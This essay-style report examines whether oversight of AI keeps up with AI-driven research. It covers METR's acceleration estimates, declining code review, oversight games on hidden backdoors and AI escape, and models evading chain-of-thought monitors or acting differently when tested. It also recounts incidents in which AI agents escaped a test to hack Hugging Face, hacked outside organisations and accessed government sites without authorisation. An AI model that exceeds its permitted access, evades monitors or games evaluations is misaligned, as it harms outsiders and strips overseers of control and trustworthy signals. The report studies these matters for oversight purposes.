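Anthropic says the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. The company surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model had quadrupled their output. Anthropic thinks the real figure is a bit lower. Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic produces, provided each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

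A reviewer who checks every line has eight times as much code to read, even if productivity has risen much less.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the company's data and expects Claude to lead its internal research by mid-2027. Six months of rapid growth is a short record for such a forecast.

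### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

If AI speeds up research, overseers also have less time to examine each model before the next one arrives. METR studied this acceleration at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

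METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing power, staffing, code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and answers that an examiner can grade. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, METR's main estimate would mean that it rose by 19 points the next year.

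| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure for its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

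The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The alternative analyses change other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and most fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure may be lower with other developers included because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling.

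METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff still use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR heard of early signs that AI may soon make important contributions on its own.

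Anthropic's promises to delay "highly capable" models depend partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so it matters how much of the speedup is due to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times. At the same 80% share, AI alone would have doubled the pace once the overall pace reached 2.25 times the old one, which is within the range METR considers possible. In a comment that thezvi quotes, METR's Ajeya Cotra concludes from the report and the policy that Anthropic already appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

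Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the results.

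Staff surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on missing evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it would like. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find much acceleration, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the result. Outsiders still cannot check how METR weighed the evidence.

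Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions, in which he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up too. This is a much weaker reason to withhold the details from a regulator that can protect secrets than from competitors. Thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

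The redactions also matter because Anthropic's public statements had been more reassuring than its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version of the August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The two descriptions differ little numerically, but a reader of the public version would have had less reason to suspect that Anthropic was close to its own threshold.

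Six months can pass between Anthropic's Risk Reports. At 1.9 times the old pace, that period brings as much progress as about 11 months did before, so the company would have to report about every three months to keep the amount of progress per report the same. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, none of which a regulator would have seen if it examined models only at release.

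METR found no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or research methods that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this finding. Lorica (2026) also cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that results on tasks with clear answers may not apply to more complex work.

### How much of the work people review

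The most detailed data on human review come from a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged code changes within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can comment on or approve before the company merges it.

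Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. To estimate how much of the increase AI caused, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

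The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more developers were also contributing. The number of people reviewing changes rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The last two rows of the table divide all changes by those that a person reviewed or commented on.

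| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes made for each one a person reviewed | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Changes made for each one a person commented on | 2.6 | 4.8 |

These ratios understate the increase in the number of changes that no person reviewed. For every 1,000 changes the company used to make in a given period, 110 had no human review. By April 2026, it was making 3,100 in the same time, and 992 had none. People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number they did not review rose about ninefold. Since only about 16% of all changes had no automated review, automated tools probably checked at least half of the changes that no person reviewed.

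Human review also became less thorough, at least by the one measure available. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but a quick click would also satisfy a company policy that requires a person to approve every change. To maintain its earlier rate of human review without giving each reviewer more work, the company would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had.

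An AI developer could instead reserve human review for the most important changes. For example, its safety team could require a named reviewer to write an assessment of any change to the software that monitors agents, and leave routine changes to automated review. The team would need the power to block a change that lacked an assessment, but not a veto over the rest of the company's work.

A count of changes understates how much AI systems do, because an agent may read files, run commands and discard several attempts before it proposes one change. At the software company, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while changes per developer rose only about 1.7 times. If spending is proportional to the number of steps an agent takes, each change took roughly 12 times as many steps by the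 end. The real increase may be smaller, since some developers were switching from another tool and the price of each step may have changed.

For overseers of agents, the most useful ratio would be:

actions per reviewed action = actions taken ÷ actions a person reviewed

Anthropic's code output grew eightfold, but the ratio of code produced to code reviewed also depends on how much code people review. If they review twice as much as before, the ratio has quadrupled, and if they review eight times as much, it hasn't changed. METR's public summary of the data it saw at Anthropic includes lines of code and spending on agents, but does not list how much code people reviewed.

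At OpenAI, a person began reviewing the September 2026 alert within three minutes, but that is only one response time. Calculating the share of agents' actions that people examined would require counts of both the actions taken and the actions examined. The share of activity that the monitors cover also matters, because a quick response to alerts does not protect against activity that cannot trigger an alert. The size of the safety team would help less, since 50 people might spend all their time reading agents' records or all of it designing tests.

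### Whether less human review has caused harm

The software company's data show that AI-written code outgrew human review, but not that quality fell. The share of changes that the company later reversed fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

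Other results are less reassuring. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold, according to the researchers' statistical model. They could not tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. Reversals per developer also rose 1.4-fold, even though they fell as a share of all changes. The company might accept this in exchange for more software, but a hospital that relied on its product would care about the number of failures as well as the rate.

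These measures also miss any fault that nobody notices. This matters more at an AI developer, where a misaligned model might quietly weaken the software that monitors it. If one AI-written change in 100,000 did this, a record as large as the software company's would contain about two such changes, too few to affect the overall rate of reversals. A developer could look for such faults by having skilled reviewers check a random sample of the changes that only automated tools had reviewed and record what those tools missed.

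In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic chose that threshold to give warning before the danger became severe, so crossing it would be a reason to strengthen oversight even if catastrophic risks are still low.

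## Experiments on whether oversight keeps up with capability

The software company's records show how much AI-written code people review, but not how many harmful changes a reviewer would catch. Experimenters can measure this because they plant the faults themselves or choose tasks with known answers.

### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play games in which one player tries to get away with something and another, usually weaker, tries to prevent it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the gap between two ratings predicts who will win:

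overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the overseer's. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points below their opponent wins about one game in 11.

Each model had a general rating, based on a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and a separate rating for each role in each game. General ability helps more in some roles than in others, and only up to a point. In a simple counting game the researchers tried first, the weakest models all played badly. Stronger models played better, until they were strong enough to find the perfect strategy and extra ability made no difference.

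Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 60% of the time would all succeed only 13% of the time. The table gives the estimated success rate of the best chain when the target's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

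| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find one hidden opponent through discussion and votes | 13.5% | Helps the villagers more than the opponent |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Helps the judge but not the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor finds malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% | Helps the attacker more than the auditor |
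| Wargames | A monitor keeps a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% | Helps the monitor but hardly helps the AI |

In every game except Debate, the overseer would fail about nine times in ten. Debate looks better, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. If a safety team had only a weak model to help it judge a much stronger one, a veto would do little good because the team would rarely know when to use it. The power to keep the model off the internet or away from important code would help more, since the team could use it without first catching the model misbehaving.

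Oversight generally succeeds more often when the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees is smaller. A developer could therefore give its overseers the right to refuse any new model that is too far ahead of the best model they trust. This would limit how much capability could increase at each step, however many customers the developer has.

The percentages are weak evidence about real companies. The researchers told the models to misbehave, so the results do not show how often a model would try unprompted. The malicious code was often obvious to people, and escaping in a role-playing game is very different from escaping a real company. More capable models' malicious code worked more often, but the code that worked was no harder to detect. A real attack spread over many files could be much harder to find.

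Engels and colleagues also calculate how the risk builds over repeated rounds of oversight. If each new model has a 10% chance of permanently escaping control, the chance that the developer still has control falls to one half after 6.6 models. That takes about two years if a model arrives every 110 days and ten months if one arrives every 45 days. A developer that speeds up therefore needs more reliable oversight of each model to keep its yearly risk the same.

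Later researchers have looked for ways to limit a model while it works without relying on an overseer to judge it correctly each time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for example, proposes a method with mathematical guarantees for agents that take many actions in sequence. More of the recent evidence, however, concerns whether overseers can still see what a model is doing.

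### Reading a model's reasoning

Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts. This is useful only if the text reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI was optimistic about this in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the experiment. Researchers tested more than 13 models on over 14,000 tasks that included an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1%, and most were below 10%.

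By September, this had changed. In tests on more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning as instructed 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The rates for two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, were 16.1% and 1.7%. All three figures are for reasoning of similar length. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 Thinking at a different length, so the 0.3% it reported for that model in March is not directly comparable.

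OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it sometimes went undetected when researchers told it to evade the monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from such adversarial tests. It also reports that Astra respected safety limits better than Sol and received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

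When a model is harder to monitor, fewer flags don't necessarily mean that it behaves better. If Sol and Astra each misbehave 100 times, and monitors catch 80 cases with Sol and 40 with Astra, Astra receives half as many flags for the same amount of misbehavior. Astra's better results on other tests make this explanation less likely, but they don't rule it out. An overseer who wants to relax a restriction because flags have fallen should first plant known faults and check that the monitors still catch the same share of them.

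In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) predicted in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that OpenAI's models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. They studied two measures that they call imperfect stand-ins for monitorability: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well models control the reasoning they do write. Models that predict text better also tend to solve more problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. In the March experiment, however, one form of reinforcement learning had reduced that control to less than a tenth of its earlier level, so the effect seems to depend on how developers train a model.

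California's attorney general has since cited the study in a lawsuit against OpenAI as finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The study's conclusion is narrower because it covers only a model's written reasoning, and overseers can also examine a model's actions and internal activity.

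The UK's AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on its own tests of models before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Thezvi adds that monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

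Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree not to exceed certain capability limits until they can monitor models well enough, for instance with a method that succeeds reading the models' reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse and doubts that AI's help with safety research will keep pace with the fastest possible progress in capability. Under this proposal, developers would have to show that overseers could still tell what a model was doing, and overseers could justify a halt without proving that the model was dangerous.

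### AI researchers that correct other models

Overseers would have less to catch if AI systems could remove bad behaviour from models before deployment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small target model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

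A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a model from 60 points to 70 out of 100 would close a quarter of the gap. The agents reduced all ten failures, and their leading methods also improved results on a test they had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, in two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, leaving most of it open.

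Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding training. One researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200.

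The contest favored the agents. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, so they could not improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

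In another trial, closer to what a developer would need, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. A weaker model can therefore help correct a stronger one, at least when the difference is small and the audit measures the right failures.

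The researchers also checked whether the agents cheated. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 did the research and also confirmed the suspected cases of cheating, so a blind spot in the model could affect both jobs. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Their results apply only to failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of safety research is too vague for such measurement. For instance, there is no known correct answer against which to check a judgment that the evidence shows a model is safe enough. Even honest AI agents doing this research could make errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving the developer confident in an unsafe model.

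### People who approve AI output

Human reviewers could catch some of these errors, but they may become less careful as they approve more work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who reviewed code from AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, the rate rose for 65%.

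The amount of effort people put into their comments fits habituation better than it fits learning when to trust the agents, although better code could also justify more approvals. Because the evidence comes from ordinary work, it can't separate the effect of volume from the effects of everything else that changed. A developer could test volume directly by randomly assigning some reviewers 50 requests a day and others 500, with the same number of planted faults in each group.

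*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action in a day. A selective filter sends the reviewer only five actions and has a 70% chance of including the harmful one. The reviewer is rested and recognises it 90% of the time, so the harm is stopped 63% of the time. A cautious filter sends 300 actions and has a 98% chance of including the harmful one, but the reviewer is tired and recognises it only half the time, so the harm is stopped 49% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the best level of caution depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

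A company may not notice that its human review is getting worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers can come to trust automated output too much, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work, all before any visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to test reviewers, rotating them between tasks and removing targets that reward them for output. It also recommends that nobody review work if they would benefit from its approval. A safety team would need authority over staffing and workloads to enforce these measures, since the product manager may set the targets.

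### Which decisions AI checkers can take

AI checkers are already useful for monitoring activity that no person has time to read. OpenAI replayed the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face attack through its newer monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after it knew about the attack, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new attack would be. Still, a developer loses little by letting such a system raise alerts and pause individual jobs, and could gain a day to respond.

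Developers can also let AI agents search for ways to reduce a known failure, provided people choose the tests and keep some of them hidden. The evidence does not support letting AI checkers approve a release, accept a safety case or relax the limits on another model, because those decisions depend on dangers that the available tests may not cover. The monitorability results are a reason to give AI checkers less of this authority as the models they check improve, unless new tests show that the checkers have improved too.

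Even a well-designed test may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six OpenAI models in a safety test of whether they respected warnings and in similar real coding tasks. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

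A model's guess about the purpose of the test also seemed to affect its score. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they guessed the opposite aim. This test understated the models' safety, but another could overstate it. An overseer cannot add a fixed correction to future scores, because the real tasks only roughly matched the test and six models are a small sample.

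Predicting how a company behaves is harder still. In the Debate and Backdoor Code games, the overseer only had to reach the right judgment to win. In a company, someone has to read the alert, believe it and have permission to act on it, perhaps the day before a launch the chief executive has already announced. Staff may also have ignored ten false alarms that week. To test how the company responds, an experiment would need to include those pressures and record both whether the checker found the fault and whether the launch stopped.

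## Cases in which the power to stop was tested

AI developers have had to decide whether to stop a model or a test under pressures that experiments usually leave out, such as investors, launch dates and alerts that nobody understood at first. In several cases, the people involved had the power to stop but used it late.

### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this without anyone's consent. But they gave little explanation, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted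 to remove him were leaving the board.

A law firm later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted within its authority, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The dismissal shows that a board may be unable to enforce a lawful decision if staff and investors can threaten the company's survival. It is not an example of a board stopping a dangerous model, but a board that cancelled a very profitable release could face the same threat, especially if employees owned shares.

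### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to launch an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company completed the launch on 25 April, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas.

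OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began returning users to the previous version on 28 April, which took about another day. The response was fairly quick, but about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days exposed a great many of them to the fault. OpenAI later admitted that launching the update was a mistake and promised to let doubts like the testers' block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

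The testers could only advise. If they had been able to delay the launch for two weeks, OpenAI might have designed a test for the problem they sensed. Such a power would also delay harmless updates. If testers objected to ten of 50 updates and were right about one, nine good updates would reach users two weeks late, which is a small loss if the tenth would have harmed many people.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

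In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to ExploitGym, a test they were taking that measures how well models can exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models have so the test would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal service and about 700 joined the attack.

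OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several earlier points at which staff saw signs of trouble.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there was internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | OpenAI mentions no stop |
| 27 June | An alert led them to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the internal service | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
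| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, which had crashed | Staff took it offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert showed unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run | Staff stopped the tests and, on 20 July, found evidence of a link to Hugging Face |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI's stop came about a week too late to prevent any of the damage. It also came about three weeks after on-call staff let the test continue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, because it did not yet know its agents were responsible.

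Misjudgement seems to explain this delay better than lack of authority does. OpenAI describes no case in which a manager refused a staff request to end the test. On-call staff thought a stop was unnecessary, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. A committee with a veto would have had the same trouble unless somebody had explained the alerts to it. Still, OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests responsibility for these decisions had been unclear.

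The restart on 7 July may have been the most damaging mistake. OpenAI had found a serious breach, repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed testing two days later. Agents reached the internet again within about a day and later exploited a flaw that OpenAI had not known about. Before the restart, someone needed to ask what would happen if the agents found another weakness. A company could let one person stop a test but require a second body to approve its restart, because that body would be less eager for the results than the team running the test.

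The test had no customers, so reach played no part in the delay. Speed mattered less than one might expect. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That is an average of only two or three a minute, so a person watching could have followed much of the attack. The agents did move quickly once inside, going from their first foothold to broad control over several of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

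The number and capability of the agents added to the difficulty. Agents shared their discoveries, so each could soon use what the others had found, and they found flaws that OpenAI's security staff did not know about. The design of the test made this worse. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An overseer with the power to require changes could have had staff remove impossible tasks without cancelling the test. Identifying those tasks would have been hard, because an unsolved task may only be too difficult for current models.

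### OpenAI's later pauses

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it had more trouble finding everything it needed to stop than deciding to stop. It ended the running ExploitGym tests and, by 23 July, reported that it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Staff then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after they had linked the agents to Hugging Face. A developer that runs more models will need a complete list of them before anyone's power to stop them is fully effective.

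OpenAI also changed what staff should do when they are unsure about a severe alert. They now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. Under this rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, rather than a reason to stop it. OpenAI was also building software to end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert. This is sensible because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends.

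An incident on Sunday 20 September may have tested the new rule. A model in training reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. California alleges that the training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the problem, IBTimes UK reports. If this is true, and the alert was severe enough for the rule to apply, OpenAI took about four times as long to stop the run as its own rule allowed. Most of the delay would have come after the review began, so faster monitoring would have done little to shorten it.

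OpenAI has also paused training more broadly. In August, it suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Management had chosen to pause and would also decide when to restart.

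On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was delaying another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. The company had planned to release the model in October, and no customer had it yet. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

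It is unclear who made the final decision or whether anyone opposed it. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI had just paused training because its agents had misbehaved. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its instructions would have been unusually hard to defend that week, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny.

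The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team is about who would spot the next problem. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denies having disbanded the team. It told Constantin (2026), for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

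Neither account shows that anyone lost the power to stop a model. The division of work, which Constantin treats as undisputed, could still make warnings harder to connect. Before the Hugging Face attack, different employees had seen different signs of trouble, and the leaders in charge of the response did not understand how those signs were related. Because each risk has a separate owner, connecting the warnings depends largely on whether Jain receives them all and has time to compare them.

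### Anthropic's pauses and delay

Anthropic also learned too late that its tests had harmed outsiders, so management could not use its power to stop them in time. In July 2026, the company disclosed that staff had reviewed 141,000 past evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Some of the tests dated back to April. Anthropic then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

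On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, and Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports that Anthropic could extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory.

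The company used the time to improve its security and alignment work. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher safety standard and denied that any incident or credible concern about one had prompted it.

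The six-week delay was more than a third of the roughly 110 days between major releases. Amodei called it substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic announced it to new shareholders 11 days after joining the stock market on 19 November. This is good evidence that a developer can accept a costly delay without an accident forcing it to. It is less useful for judging the company's internal overseers, because the chief executive supported the delay and nobody is known to have had to overrule management. It also doesn't show whether Anthropic would wait six months if its safeguards needed that long and its competitors kept going.

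### The order against Fable 5

The export controls of June 2026 made Anthropic stop offering two models it wanted to keep selling. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models within about a day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it affected internal deployment as well as sales.

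In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, which described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and concluded that other public models had the same level of ability. It also pointed out that the US government was among the groups that had spent thousands of hours in total testing the safeguards before launch.

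If Anthropic was right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used another company's model. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger and knew only the evidence that officials had shared, so outsiders cannot tell from its statement whether the government had a stronger case. The order clearly shows that an outside body can stop a model quickly, but it is weak evidence about whether such a body will choose the right model to stop.

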